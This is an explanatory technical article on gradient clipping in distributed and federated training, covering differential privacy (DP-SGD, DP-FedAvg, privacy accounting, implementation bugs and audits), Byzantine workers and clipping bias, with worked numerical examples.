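# Gradient clipping for privacy and against adversarial participants in distributed training

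## What clipping does to a gradient, and the two dangers it is used against

Training adjusts a machine-learning model step by step along vectors called gradients. Gradient clipping shortens any of these vectors whose length exceeds a set limit, without changing its direction. Engineers adopted it in the early 2010s to keep training stable. Researchers later found two protective uses for it in distributed training, where many machines train one model together. Combined with random noise, clipping can hide whether any particular person's data went into the model. It also limits how far a participant that sends harmful vectors can push the model. The two uses rely on different assumptions about whom to trust.

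### One round of distributed training

A trainable model is a function with adjustable numbers called parameters. A loss function measures how badly the model predicts the training examples, and the gradient is the vector of the loss's slopes, one per parameter. The gradient points in the direction that increases the loss fastest, so training moves the parameters a small step in the opposite direction. Using all the data at every step would take too much computation, so stochastic gradient descent (SGD) averages the gradients of a small random batch of examples.

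Distributed training splits this work among n workers and a server. *Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization* (Karimireddy, He and Jaggi, 2021) formalises a setup in which, each round, every worker computes a gradient at the current parameters and sends a message to the server, which then updates the parameters.

Suppose four hospitals train a model that predicts an outcome as w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + b, where a₁ and a₂ are two measurements. All three parameters start at 0, so the model predicts 0 for everyone. Each hospital has one patient record in its batch. If the loss is half the squared error, the gradient for a record is the error multiplied by (a₁, a₂, 1).

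| Hospital | Measurements | Outcome | Error (prediction minus outcome) | Gradient sent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (2, 1) | 1 | −1 | (−2, −1, −1) |
| 2 | (1, 3) | 2 | −2 | (−2, −6, −2) |
| 3 | (0, 1) | −1 | 1 | (0, 1, 1) |
| 4 | (4, 2) | 1 | −1 | (−4, −2, −1) |

The server averages the four vectors and gets (−2, −2, −0.75). With a step size of 0.1, it moves the parameters from (0, 0, 0) to (0.2, 0.2, 0.075). The average loss falls from 0.875 to about 0.38, although the prediction for hospital 3's patient gets worse. The server then sends out the new parameters for the next round.

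Training in which the data stay with their owners, as here, is called federated learning, and the workers are often called clients. *Cascading Gradient Inversion via LT-Code Inspired Peeling in Federated Learning* (Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi, 2026) describes the two standard versions. In FedSGD, each client returns a gradient, as the hospitals did. In FedAvg, each client takes several training steps on its own data and returns the net change in the model. The clients may be a few organisations that stay for the whole training run (cross-silo) or many phones and other devices that may each take part only once (cross-device).

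### The clipping rule

Koloskova, Hendrikx and Stich (2023), in *Revisiting Gradient Clipping*, write the operation as

clip(g) = g · min(1, C/‖g‖)

where ‖g‖ is the length of the vector g and C is the clipping threshold. A vector no longer than C passes through unchanged. A longer one shrinks by the factor C/‖g‖, which brings its length to exactly C. With C = 2, hospital 3's gradient, of length 1.41, stays as it is. Hospital 2's has length 6.63, so clipping multiplies it by 0.30 and produces (−0.60, −1.81, −0.60).

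The vectors of length at most C form a ball of radius C around the origin, and clipping projects every vector onto that ball, meaning that it moves the vector to the nearest point of the ball. If a vector g lies outside the ball, its distance to any point v inside is at least ‖g‖ − ‖v‖, and hence at least ‖g‖ − C. The clipped vector lies at exactly that distance from g.

Clipping projects vectors onto a ball of radius C, so any two clipped vectors lie at most 2C apart. This projection also never moves two vectors further apart. *Statistical Inference for Differentially Private Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2025) uses both facts to show that replacing one person's data changes a clipped gradient by at most 2C, and by no more than it would have changed the unclipped one.

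### Origin

Clipping began as a way to control exploding gradients in recurrent neural networks, which process a sequence by applying the same weights repeatedly. Pascanu, Mikolov and Bengio (2012), in *On the difficulty of training Recurrent Neural Networks*, showed the problem in a model with a single linear unit. After t steps its state is x₀wᵗ, and the slope of that state with respect to the weight w is t·x₀·wᵗ⁻¹. For 50 steps and x₀ = 1, the slope is about 0.29 when w = 0.9 and about 5,300 when w = 1.1. A training step proportional to the larger slope moves the parameters far away and can undo what the network has learned. The paper's solution was to scale the gradient down to a threshold length whenever it exceeded that length.

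Tomas Mikolov's 2012 doctoral thesis, which Koloskova and colleagues credit with the original idea of gradient clipping, capped each entry of the gradient separately. This can change the gradient's direction. For example, capping the entries of (3, 4) at 1 gives (1, 1), whereas rescaling the whole vector to length 1 gives (0.6, 0.8). Pascanu and colleagues rescaled the whole vector so that each step would still go downhill on the current batch, but found that the two methods behaved similarly in practice. On a character-prediction task, clipping lowered the test error from 1.50 to 1.42 bits per character. The training error also fell, so they concluded that clipping helps by improving optimisation, not by preventing overfitting.

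Privacy researchers adopted gradient clipping soon afterwards, most influentially Abadi, McMahan and colleagues in *Deep Learning with Differential Privacy* (2016). Karimireddy and colleagues used it in a defence against adversarial workers in 2021.

### One vector among ten

Both protective uses of clipping depend on how much a single vector can change an average. Replacing one of ten vectors of length about 1 with a vector of length 1000 moves their plain average by about 100, so the other nine have little effect on the result.

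If we clip every vector to C = 1 before averaging, the old vector and its replacement each have length at most 1, so they are at most 2 apart. The average therefore moves by at most 2C/n = 0.2, whether the replacement's original length was 1000 or a billion.

The average moves by the full 0.2 only if the two vectors have length C and point in opposite directions. If a vector is removed without a replacement and the server still divides by ten, the average changes by at most C/n = 0.1. Privacy papers use both conventions, so their bounds can differ by a factor of two without either being wrong. *Efficient Differentially Private Fine-Tuning of LLMs via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) considers replacing a record, which changes the sum of clipped gradients by up to 2C. Abadi and colleagues consider adding or removing a record, which changes the sum by up to C.

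If f of the n vectors are bad, the bound becomes 2Cf/n, so with C = 1, three bad vectors out of ten can move the average by up to 0.6. How much harm that does depends on the other seven. If they point in nearly the same direction, their average has a length near 1 and the step still goes roughly the right way. If they mostly cancel, as they tend to late in training, the shift of 0.6 may be larger than their average.

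### Danger one: the data leak out

The server can reconstruct a patient record even though the hospitals never sent one. Hospital 2 sent (−2, −6, −2). Dividing the first two entries by the third gives (1, 3), the patient's measurements. The third entry is the error, and since the model predicted 0, the outcome must have been 2.

Real networks leak in much the same way. Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi studied networks whose first layer connects every input to every neuron and sets negative values to zero. If only one example in a batch activates a neuron, dividing that neuron's weight gradient by its bias gradient gives the example. The attacker subtracts the recovered example's contribution from the total gradient, which leaves other neurons with a single unknown example, and repeats. A server that only observed one honest FedSGD round recovered 94–100% of the images in ImageNet batches of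 up to 128. Earlier single-round attacks recovered only about half of a batch of 100, even when the attacker controlled the network's parameters. The result depends on that type of first layer and on an exact gradient, but *A Unified Control Framework for Gradient Inversion Defense in Federated Learning* (2026) also reviews attacks that work over several rounds and attacks on text.

Clipping alone does not stop this, because it multiplies the whole vector by one number and so preserves the ratios between entries. Hospital 2's clipped gradient, (−0.60, −1.81, −0.60), still gives (1, 3) before rounding. Only the outcome is now uncertain, because clipping removes the size of the error. Noise provides the protection, and clipping limits the size of each gradient so that a fixed amount of noise is enough.

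A finished model can leak too. *Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) surveys earlier work in which attackers extracted hundreds of verbatim training sequences, some rare and sensitive, from language models they could only query. *Extracting books from production language models* (2026) reports long near-verbatim passages of books from commercial systems. But in one comparison in *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (2026), capable models reproduced matched text from outside the training data at essentially the same rate as text from inside it, because they were copying it from the prompt, so evidence of a leak has to show that the output depended on the training data.

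The goal of privacy is that anyone who sees the result of training should see almost the same thing whether or not one particular person's data took part. Differential privacy sets a numerical limit on the difference. Abadi and colleagues assume a strong adversary who knows the training procedure, holds the finished parameters and may even control all the other training data. In central privacy, the data owners trust the server, which sees their vectors and adds noise to the combined result. In local privacy, they don't trust the server, so each worker adds noise before sending anything. *Optimal Byzantine-resilient Federated Learning with User-level Differential Privacy* (2026) assumes a trustworthy server, calls this assumption standard in regulated domains, and lists it as a limitation.

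### Danger two: a participant sends harmful updates

With plain averaging, one worker that knows the others' vectors can set the average to any value. Suppose hospital 4 wants the server to step exactly uphill, along (2, 2, 0.75) instead of (−2, −2, −0.75). The other three vectors sum to (−4, −6, −2), so hospital 4 sends (12, 14, 5) to produce that average. If the server first clips all four vectors to C = 2, hospital 4's shrinks to (1.26, 1.47, 0.52) and the average becomes about (−0.25, −0.04, 0.03). This step is far shorter than the honest one but still goes downhill.

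Karimireddy and colleagues assume that f of the n workers may send any vector at all, because they are malicious or have broken down, and can see everything the honest workers compute. The literature calls these adversarial workers Byzantine. The server is honest, and the same f workers remain adversarial throughout training. The goal is for training to still reach a model that does well on the honest workers' loss. Bounding the harm in a single round is not enough by itself, because small pushes in the same direction add up over many rounds.

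Workers that nobody has vetted have already trained large models. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes a language model with 72 billion parameters, trained on about 1.1 trillion tokens (pieces of text) over the internet by participants who were free to join and leave. A validator scores each submission by how much it lowers the loss on small test batches. The system also scales submissions relative to their median length, so that no participant can dominate the average with an abnormally large one. This is similar to clipping, except that the scale depends on the submissions themselves. *Agora* (2026) describes an 8.6-billion-parameter model that 330 contributors, mostly with consumer graphics cards, trained in 40 days.

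### Which vector to clip

The rule is always the same, but its protection depends on where in the computation it acts.

Per-example clipping limits each training example's gradient to a norm of at most C before averaging. In a batch of B examples, adding or removing one then changes the average by at most C/B. This is the usual choice for privacy, but a person's influence still grows with the number of examples they contributed. It also gives no protection against an adversarial worker, which can skip the clipping because it happens on the worker's own machine.

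In per-worker clipping, the server shortens the single vector that each worker sends, so no worker can move the average by more than 2C/n. If each worker is one person's phone, this also limits each person's influence. If each worker is a hospital, the bound for one patient is the same 2C/n as for the whole hospital. Noise calibrated to that bound would have to hide the whole hospital's contribution, and with few hospitals the noise would be large.

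Most deep learning uses whole-batch clipping, which averages the gradients and then shortens the average if it is longer than C. Abadi and colleagues remark that this usually suffices for purposes other than privacy. It caps the length of the step but does not limit what any one person or worker contributes to it. Suppose ten vectors of length 1 all point east and C = 1. Their average is 1 east, which clipping leaves unchanged. If one of them is replaced by a vector of length 1000 pointing west, the average becomes 99.1 west, and clipping reduces it to 1 west. One vector has reversed the step, a change of 2. If the server had clipped each vector before averaging, the average would have moved only from 1 east to 0.8 east. With whole-batch clipping, the possible change stays at 2C however large the batch is. *DataGuard* (2026), which compares per-example and per-batch clipping, also gives 2C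 for the batch version.

Whole-batch clipping has the advantage that it can shrink the average gradient but cannot change its direction. *How Does Muon Work in Private Deep Learning?* (Gaponov, Malinovsky and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with three one-dimensional gradients, 4, −1 and −1. Their average is 2/3, which stays positive when clipped. Clipping each gradient to 1 before averaging gives −1/3, which has the wrong sign. This is an extreme case of clipping bias.

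Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Batch Clipping and Adaptive Layerwise Clipping for Differential Private Stochastic Gradient Descent*, nevertheless used whole-batch clipping for privacy. They wanted to train networks with batch normalisation, which rescales signals using statistics of the whole batch and which per-example clipping cannot train properly. They clip the batch average and add noise in proportion to 2C, which gives a valid guarantee. With this method and separate thresholds for each layer, the image classifier ResNet-18 converged on the CIFAR-10 dataset, while the version with per-example clipping did not. However, batch clipping needs more noise for the same guarantee. Per-example clipping adds noise to a sum of m gradients and then divides by m, whereas batch clipping adds it directly to the average, so a batch of 100 examples carries 100 times as much noise in each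 step. Nguyen and colleagues ran their experiments with little noise and acknowledge that the resulting privacy is weak.

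## How clipping and noise together give differential privacy

Differential privacy limits how much the probabilities of a random procedure's results can change between two datasets that differ in one record. A training run can meet such a limit by clipping each gradient and then adding noise.

### The definition

Abadi and colleagues write the definition for a randomised procedure M, such as a whole training run. M satisfies (ε, δ)-differential privacy if, for any two adjacent datasets d and d′ and any set S of possible results,

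Pr[M(d) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(d′) ∈ S] + δ

In their experiments, two datasets are adjacent if one contains a single record that the other lacks. Either dataset can be the one with the extra record, so the limit holds in both directions.

Let S be the set of models that predict the outcome of hospital 2's patient to within 0.1, and suppose training without that patient's record produces such a model 10% of the time. With ε = 0.5, e^ε is about 1.65, so training with the record can produce such a model at most 16.5% of the time, plus δ. With ε = 2, the factor is 7.4. With ε = 8, it is almost 3,000, so the bound limits only very rare events.

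The same inequality limits how well anyone can guess whether a record was in the data. Let S be the set of results that make the guesser answer yes. If the guesser answers yes 1% of the time when the record is absent, then at ε = 0.5 they can answer yes at most about 1.65% of the time when it is present. At ε = 8 the same calculation gives more than 100%, so the inequality sets no limit on this guesser. It still limits a more cautious one: if they answer yes only once in 100,000 times when the record is absent, they answer yes less than about 3% of the time when it is present.

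The original definition had no δ, a term that allows the limit to fail with a small probability. Abadi and colleagues prefer a δ smaller than one over the number of records. This matters because a procedure that publishes each record in full with probability δ satisfies the definition even with ε = 0. With a million records and δ = 10⁻⁵, that procedure would expose ten people on average.

The limit holds whatever else the observer knows. It also holds after any further computation on the result that doesn't use the data again, so an owner can publish a privately trained model and let anyone query or modify it. Differential privacy does not hide what the model would have learned without the person's data, such as a link between a measurement and an illness that everyone else's records also show.

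### One step of DP-SGD

One could train normally and add noise to the finished parameters. Abadi and colleagues rejected this because nobody has a useful bound on how much the finished parameters depend on one record, and enough noise for the worst case would ruin the model. Their algorithm, DP-SGD (differentially private stochastic gradient descent), limits each record's influence at every training step:

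1. Draw a random batch by including each of the N training examples independently with probability q. The batch size varies, with an average of L = qN.
2. Compute the gradient of each example in the batch separately.
3. Clip each of these gradients to length C.
4. Add up the clipped gradients, and add to every entry of the sum an independent random number from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation zC.
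5. Divide by L and move the parameters a small step in the opposite direction.

We can run one step on the four hospital records, with every record in the batch, C = 2 and z = 1. The clipped gradients add up to (−3.98, −2.50, −0.86). The noise has a standard deviation of 2 on each entry, and one draw might be (1.1, −2.4, 0.7), making the sum (−2.88, −4.90, −0.16). Dividing by 4 and using a step size of 0.1 moves the parameters from zero to about (0.07, 0.12, 0.00). The step still goes in roughly the right direction, but the noise has visibly changed it.

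Without hospital 2's record, the sum before noise would have been (−3.38, −0.69, −0.25), which is exactly 2 away from the original sum. Adding or removing an example changes the sum by that example's clipped gradient, so the sensitivity, the most that one record can change the sum, is C. For replacing a record it is 2C, because two clipped vectors can be up to 2C apart. Since z is the noise measured in units of the sensitivity, a system that hides replacements needs noise of 2zC for the same z.

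The other terms of the sum stay the same because the analysis compares the two runs given identical noisy results from earlier steps. Both runs therefore start the step from the same parameters, and every other example has the same gradient in both. The record can influence later steps only through results that already contain noise.

Without clipping, there is no limit on how far one record can shift the sum. In the hospital model, the gradient is the error multiplied by (a₁, a₂, 1). A record with both measurements and the outcome equal to 1,000 has an error of −1,000 and a gradient about 1.4 million long. For any amount of noise, some possible record would shift the sum by far more, and differential privacy must hold for every possible record. Scaling the noise to the longest gradient in the data doesn't help, because that length depends on the data.

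Some simple models don't need clipping if their inputs are bounded. In logistic regression, an example's gradient is its input multiplied by the difference between the predicted probability and the label, which is between −1 and 1. If every input has norm at most R, so does every gradient, and the noise can be scaled to R. Deep networks have no known bound of this kind, which is the reason Abadi and colleagues give for clipping.

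### How much noise one release needs

The classical formula for Gaussian noise, valid for ε below 1, is z = √(2 ln(1.25/δ))/ε. For ε = 0.5 and δ = 10⁻⁵, this gives z = √(2 ln(125,000))/0.5 ≈ 4.84/0.5 ≈ 9.7.

Gaussian noise is the same in every direction, so only the direction in which the two possible sums differ matters. Along that direction, the observer sees one number drawn from one of two bell curves, each with standard deviation zC, whose centres are at most C apart. With z = 9.7, that is at most about a tenth of a standard deviation. The ratio between the curves exceeds e^0.5 only for results at least about 4.8 standard deviations out, which occur less than once in a million releases, well within δ = 10⁻⁵. The formula is cautious, since an exact calculation for ε = 0.5 and δ = 10⁻⁵ gives z ≈ 7.

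For the four hospitals with C = 2 and z = 9.7, the noise added to each entry of the sum has a standard deviation of 19.4, while the sum has a length of at most 8, so the result would be useless. The sum grows with the number of records, but the noise does not. With 10,000 patients whose clipped gradients mostly agree, the sum could approach a length of 20,000.

### Thousands of steps

Training takes many steps, and each one reveals some information about the data. Adding up the ε values for 10,000 steps at ε = 0.5 each would give a total of ε = 5,000, which provides no meaningful privacy protection.

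Random sampling reduces the privacy loss from each step. When a step includes each record with probability q = 0.01, there is a 99% chance that it leaves out a given record and so reveals nothing about it. As long as the observer doesn't know which records were in the batch, ε for the step falls from 0.5 to about 0.0065, and δ shrinks by a factor of 100.

More careful accounting gives a smaller bound on the total privacy loss. The privacy loss for a result is the logarithm of the ratio of its probability with the record to its probability without it. This loss is random, positive on some steps and negative on others, so it partly cancels over many steps. Abadi and colleagues built the moments accountant to use this cancellation. For a range of positive numbers λ, it bounds the logarithm of the average of e^(λ · loss) at each step, then adds the bounds across steps. If the total for some λ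 is α, the whole run is (ε, δ)-differentially private with ε = (α + ln(1/δ))/λ. The accountant uses the λ that gives the smallest ε.

With q = 0.01, z = 4 and δ = 10⁻⁵, Abadi and colleagues' approximate bound for a single step is q²λ(λ+1)/((1−q)z²), or about 0.0000063 · λ(λ+1). At λ = 14, 10,000 steps give α ≈ 13.3, so ε = (13.3 + 11.5)/14 ≈ 1.77. Their accountant computes the same quantity numerically, without the approximation, and gives ε ≈ 1.26. The best general rule available before 2016 for combining releases, which ignores the shape of the noise, gives 9.34. After 40,000 steps the accountant gives 2.55, so quadrupling the steps roughly doubles ε.

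In general, the noise multiplier z has to grow in proportion to q√(T ln(1/δ))/ε, where T is the number of steps. Gaponov and colleagues apply this to training with a fixed number of passes through the data and a varying batch size. Doubling the batch doubles q and halves T, so z grows by a factor of √2. The noise on the average gradient still falls by a factor of √2, because it is divided by the batch size. Once z drops below about 1, it hardly changes with the batch size, and doubling the batch nearly halves the noise. Private training therefore benefits from very large batches.

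*VaultGemma* (Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues, 2025) describes a language model with a billion parameters, trained from scratch in 100,000 steps with an average batch of 517,989 sequences and z ≈ 0.61. The whole run satisfies ε ≤ 2 with δ ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰, although a single release with so little noise, computed on the whole dataset, would have an ε of about 11. The run's ε is lower because each step uses only a small sample of the data. The 13 trillion training tokens fill more than 12 billion sequences, so a given sequence has a chance of about 1 in 25,000 of being in any one batch.

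This argument depends on batches being sampled at random in the way the analysis assumes. Abadi and colleagues proved their guarantee for independent sampling, but for efficiency they shuffled the data and cut it into batches. Sinha and colleagues sample independently, then pad batches that are too small and truncate those that are too large, and their privacy accounting covers this change. *Better Batches, Better Privacy* (2026) reports an experiment in which a 2-billion-parameter Gemma 4 model was trained on 80,000 PubMed texts. A new way of choosing batches, with tighter accounting, reached the same loss as an older one at an ε 9% to 39% lower.

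### One example or one person

So far a record has meant one training example, but people often contribute many. *Learning Differentially Private Recurrent Language Models* (McMahan, Ramage and colleagues, 2017) is about training the model that suggests the next word on a phone keyboard. Every word a person types adds to the training data, and they may type the same password several times. Protecting each example does little here, because a guarantee of ε per example weakens to kε for a person who supplies k examples. For someone with 1,000 examples, ε = 0.5 per example becomes ε = 500.

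McMahan and colleagues redefined adjacent datasets as those that differ by adding or removing all of one user's examples, so their algorithm, DP-FedAvg, protects a user's whole history. In each round the server includes every user with probability q. The chosen devices train as in ordinary FedAvg, but after every local step each device clips its total change to the model since the start of the round to length C. The server adds up the changes, divides by the expected total weight of the participants, and adds Gaussian noise scaled to the sensitivity.

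Each device sends the server one vector of length at most C, however many examples its user has and however many local steps it takes, so the sensitivity calculation for DP-SGD carries over unchanged with users in place of examples. A dishonest device can skip the clipping, which removes its own user's protection and may damage the model. It doesn't expose other users, because their changes are still clipped to length at most C.

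McMahan and colleagues calculated ε for different numbers of users and rounds, with δ slightly below one over the number of users:

| Users | Average users per round | z | ε after 1 round | ε after 1,000 rounds | ε after 100,000 rounds | ε after 1,000,000 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 | 1 | 0.97 | 1.07 | 2.21 | 7.50 |
| 1 million | 1,000 | 1 | 1.17 | 1.28 | 2.44 | 8.13 |
| 1 million | 10,000 | 1 | 1.73 | 3.06 | 32.38 | 187.01 |
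| 1 million | 1,000 | 3 | 0.47 | 0.48 | 0.67 | 1.95 |
| 1 billion | 1,000 | 1 | 0.84 | 0.85 | 0.88 | 0.88 |

A larger population hardly changes the privacy loss from the first round, but it makes the loss added by later rounds almost zero. A model trained on a public dataset with 763,430 users reached ε = 4.6 with δ = 10⁻⁹. The same run on 100 million users would have given an ε of about 1.2. The model kept the accuracy of the non-private version, but training it took roughly 60 times the computation.

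User-level privacy has since become common for language models in federated learning. *Correlated Noise Provably Beats Independent Noise for Differentially Private Learning* (2023) notes that Google trains language models for phones with differential privacy. VaultGemma's guarantee instead covers one sequence of 1,024 tokens. A long document can span several sequences, the data mixture can include the same document up to seven times, and each copy counts as a separate record. Someone whose writing fills many sequences therefore has weaker protection than ε = 2.

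### Who adds the noise

DP-FedAvg is a form of central privacy because the server adds the noise. If the n workers send vectors of length at most C and the server adds noise of zC to their sum, the noise on the average is zC/n.

Under local privacy, each vector has to be private on its own, so every worker adds noise with a standard deviation of at least zC. If each adds exactly zC, independence gives the sum a standard deviation of zC√n and the average one of zC/√n. With 10,000 workers, that is 100 times as much noise as in the central case. In practice the gap is usually twice as large, because the server knows who sent each vector. The noise then has to hide the vector's contents, and replacing one clipped vector with another can change the value sent by up to 2C.

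Gilbert (2022), in *Secure Aggregation Is Not All You Need*, cites scandals and data breaches as good reasons not to trust the server. Gilbert proposes that each worker add noise that grows with the number of workers, enough that known methods of reconstructing data from an update fail. Averaging over many workers then removes much of the noise. Defeating known attacks is a weaker aim than local differential privacy, because better attacks might still succeed.

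Secure aggregation could avoid the dilemma, but Gilbert objects that it still relies on the server to be honest about who is taking part. In these cryptographic protocols, the workers add random masks to their vectors, and the masks cancel in the sum, so the server learns only the total. If each worker also adds noise with standard deviation zC/√n, the noise in the sum has standard deviation zC, as in the central case. However, a malicious server could group one victim with fake workers it controls, subtract their contributions, and read the victim's vector with only the victim's own noise on it, which is √n times too small.

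### Why clipping alone gives no guarantee

Suppose a system clips but adds no noise, and the sum is (−3.98, −2.50, −0.86) with hospital 2's record and (−3.38, −0.69, −0.25) without it. Let S contain only the first sum. The output is in S with probability 1 with the record and 0 without it, so the definition requires 1 ≤ e^ε · 0 + δ. Whatever ε is, this holds only if δ = 1, and a guarantee with δ = 1 gives no privacy. The argument doesn't depend on C, because a smaller threshold brings the two sums closer together but an observer who sees the exact numbers can still tell them apart.

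*Stealing Exact Training Data from Other Clients during Federated Learning* (Shrikanth, Dambalkar and colleagues, 2026) tests whether adding many people's gradients together hides each person's gradient in practice. The attacker is an ordinary participant. Every participant receives the model before and after a round, so the attacker can get the average gradient from the difference, then subtract its own part to obtain the average over everyone else.

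The attacker then reconstructs the others' sentences. In many language models, the gradient of the input layer is nonzero only for words that occurred in the data, which reveals those words to the attacker. The attacker searches for ways to combine them into candidate sentences, guided by the rest of the gradient and by how probable the text is under the model. For each candidate, the attacker computes the gradient it would have produced and checks whether that gradient is present in the average with a consistent scale. The attacker then subtracts the gradients of the confirmed sentences and repeats the search, much as in Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi's attack on images.

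With four participants contributing 32 short movie-review sentences each, the attack recovered 51 of the 128 sentences word for word on its first pass and 100 after seven more, with no false ones. Clipping did not change the total, because the attack already estimates a scale for each sentence and so is unaffected when clipping rescales the update. When Shrikanth and colleagues added Gaussian noise to the gradient, the attack recovered no sentences at any noise level they tried.

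Even without any defence, the attack recovers almost nothing once the average covers too many tokens for the size of the model. It also works fully only on one family of models, in which the two main parts of each layer run in parallel. On GPT-2, which has a different design, a reduced version accepted 57 sentences, of which 38 were exactly right. Still, earlier attacks recovered no complete sentence in any of these tests. One of these was a reimplementation, written for the comparison, of the method in *SOMP* (2026), which also separates text from combined gradients but assumes that the attacker is the server.

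The zero under noise shows only that this attack fails on noisy gradients. According to *TIGER* (2026), the failure of existing attacks on noisy or coarsely rounded updates may understate the real risk. Only a value of ε covers attacks that nobody has invented yet. Sinha and colleagues compared the two kinds of evidence on a finished model, VaultGemma. They gave it the first 50 tokens of about a million training passages and checked whether it continued with the next 50. They detected no memorisation, whereas every version of Gemma trained without differential privacy reproduced some of its training text.

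### When the sensitivity is wrong

The privacy guarantee requires that one record change the gradient sum by at most C. If the software doesn't enforce this bound, training still runs and the privacy accountant still reports an ε, but that ε is invalid.

Tramèr, Terzis and colleagues (2022) describe such a case in *Debugging Differential Privacy*. A method called Backpropagation Clipping clips the signals that pass through each layer instead of the finished gradient. Its developers reported 98.9% accuracy on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, with ε = 0.21 and δ = 10⁻⁵. Tramèr and colleagues trained 100,000 models on MNIST and another 100,000 on MNIST plus one mislabelled image. They guessed that a model had been trained with the image whenever its loss on the image was below 2.64. They made this guess for 4.92% of the models trained with the image and 0.17% of the others. If ε were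 0.21, the first figure could have been at most about 0.22%. After allowing for chance, they concluded that ε was above 2.79, more than 13 times the reported value.

The cause was that the code divided the sensitivity by the batch size, which would be right only if clipping had acted on the undivided gradient. The code averaged the loss over the batch before it computed gradients, so each example's signal had already been divided by the batch size when it was clipped. One example could therefore change the average by the full threshold. With batches of 4,096, the noise was 4,096 times too small. Correct noise lowers the accuracy considerably.

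Tramèr and colleagues knew of two similar mistakes in other software. They suggest a quick check that the gradient of a batch is no longer than the claimed sensitivity multiplied by the batch size, which the faulty code fails. Their full audit took 50 hours on eight graphics processors, but they estimate that training 1,000 models, which takes about eight hours on one processor, would have been enough to refute the claim.

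Errors of this kind remain common. Cebere, Erb and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy in Theory, Bugs in Practice*, audited 12 open-source libraries and found 13 violations. Their tool runs the software on one dataset and records every noisy result, then runs it on an adjacent dataset and feeds back the same noisy results. Any remaining difference must come from the data, so the tool can check whether the two inputs to the noise step differ by more than the sensitivity the software declares. In the SmartNoise library, one function clipped outliers into a new table but then did its calculation on the old one. The declared sensitivity assumed clipping, but a single outlier could change the result by any amount. Many libraries also mishandled records containing NaN, the code for an undefined number. Comparisons with NaN usually come out false, so the test for whether a value exceeds the threshold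 can let it through.

Another problem arises in the last step of DP-SGD, which divides by the batch size. Wang, Cui and colleagues (2026) point out in *Rethinking the Security of DP-SGD* that the usual proof covers the noisy sum, while many programs divide that sum by the actual batch size or by q times the dataset size. Both numbers change slightly when a record is added, which changes the scale of the noise. This change is hard to detect from one gradient entry, but a gradient has millions of entries, each with its own noise, so an observer can estimate the scale precisely. In one setting, the standard guarantee implies that an attacker who misses half the cases should raise a false alarm more than 40% of the time, but Wang and colleagues' analysis puts the rate below 20%.

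Wang and colleagues audited four implementations and in all of them measured more leakage than the standard guarantee allows. Three relied on Opacus, Meta's widely used library for private training. Cebere and colleagues independently flagged Opacus for computing its divisor from the size of the dataset. They consider this a violation for small datasets, since the leak shrinks as the data grow, while Wang and colleagues argue that the guarantee can be significantly weaker even for large ones. Because of the computation required, Wang and colleagues ran their audits only on small datasets, so how much privacy a large training run loses in practice is still unclear. In either case, dividing by a constant chosen in advance fixes the problem, because dividing a noisy sum by a fixed number reveals nothing new.

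Audits also take much less computation than they used to. *Let's Ask Gauss* (Agrawal, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes an audit that needs only one training run. The auditor inserts many artificial examples, called canaries, into the data and leaves out others like them. At each step, the auditor measures how far the noisy gradient points in each canary's direction, then adds up these measurements over the run. The totals for included and excluded canaries form two bell curves, and the distance between the curves gives a lower bound on ε. For an image classifier trained with a proven ε of 8, the audit gave a lower bound of about 6.7, compared with 4.7 and 3.3 for two earlier single-run methods. A bound closer to the proven value makes errors easier to detect.

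An audit can show that a privacy guarantee is false, but passing one doesn't prove the guarantee holds, because a flaw may appear only with a record or code path that nobody tested. Cebere and colleagues found no violation in JAX Privacy, the library that supplied the clipping and noise for VaultGemma, and they say this result does not prove the library's guarantee.

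## How clipping biases training and slows it

Clipping changes training even when nobody adds noise and every worker is honest. With exact gradients, computed on all the data, clipped training may take longer but still ends where ordinary training could, whereas with gradients computed on samples it can stop somewhere else.

### Exact gradients: more steps to the same place

Clipping an exact gradient shortens the step but keeps its direction. For example, the loss ½x² has gradient x. If training starts at x = 10 with a step size of 0.1, each unclipped step removes 10% of the remaining distance to the minimum, and x falls below 0.01 after 66 steps. With a clipping threshold of C = 1, each step moves x by only 0.1 until x reaches 1, which takes 90 steps. Clipping has no effect after that, and another 44 steps bring x below 0.01, for a total of 134. The delay grows with the starting distance.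 From x = 100, ordinary training needs 88 steps and clipped training needs 1,034.

Koloskova and colleagues prove a general version of this for smooth losses, including the non-convex losses of neural networks. They measure progress by the length of the true gradient, which is zero wherever the loss is flat. After T steps with step size η, the average gradient length is at most of the order of

√(F₀/(ηT)) + F₀/(ηTC)

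where F₀ is the starting loss minus the lowest possible loss. Ordinary gradient descent has only the first term, and clipping adds F₀/(ηTC).

Both terms arise because the loss can fall by at most F₀ in total. An unclipped step along a gradient g lowers the loss by roughly η‖g‖², so the average of ‖g‖² over T such steps is at most about F₀/(ηT). A clipped step has length ηC and lowers the loss by about ηC‖g‖, so the average of ‖g‖ over T such steps is at most about F₀/(ηTC).

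With F₀ = 1, η = 0.1 and C = 0.1, both terms equal 0.1 after 1,000 steps. After 100,000 steps the ordinary term is 0.01 and the clipping term is 0.001. In general, the two terms are equal when the ordinary term has fallen to C, and the clipping term is smaller after that. Clipping therefore at most doubles the bound if the threshold is at least as large as the target gradient length. In Koloskova and colleagues' test with logistic regression on a small dataset, thresholds of 10⁻³ and above worked fairly well when the target was 10⁻³, but a threshold of 10⁻³ was a poor choice for the looser target of 10⁻².

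Clipping slows training more on strongly convex losses, which curve upward at least as steeply as some parabola. Ordinary gradient descent needs only a logarithmic number of steps on them, as the example above shows, so the start-up phase with short steps can take up most of the run. If R₀ is the distance from the start to the minimum, this phase adds up to on the order of R₀/(ηC) steps, multiplied by a factor that depends on how unevenly the loss curves. For ½x² that factor is 1, so the estimate is 100 steps, close to the 90 we counted. The dependence on R₀/(ηC) is unavoidable because no step is longer than ηC, but the delay does not grow as the target accuracy gets stricter.

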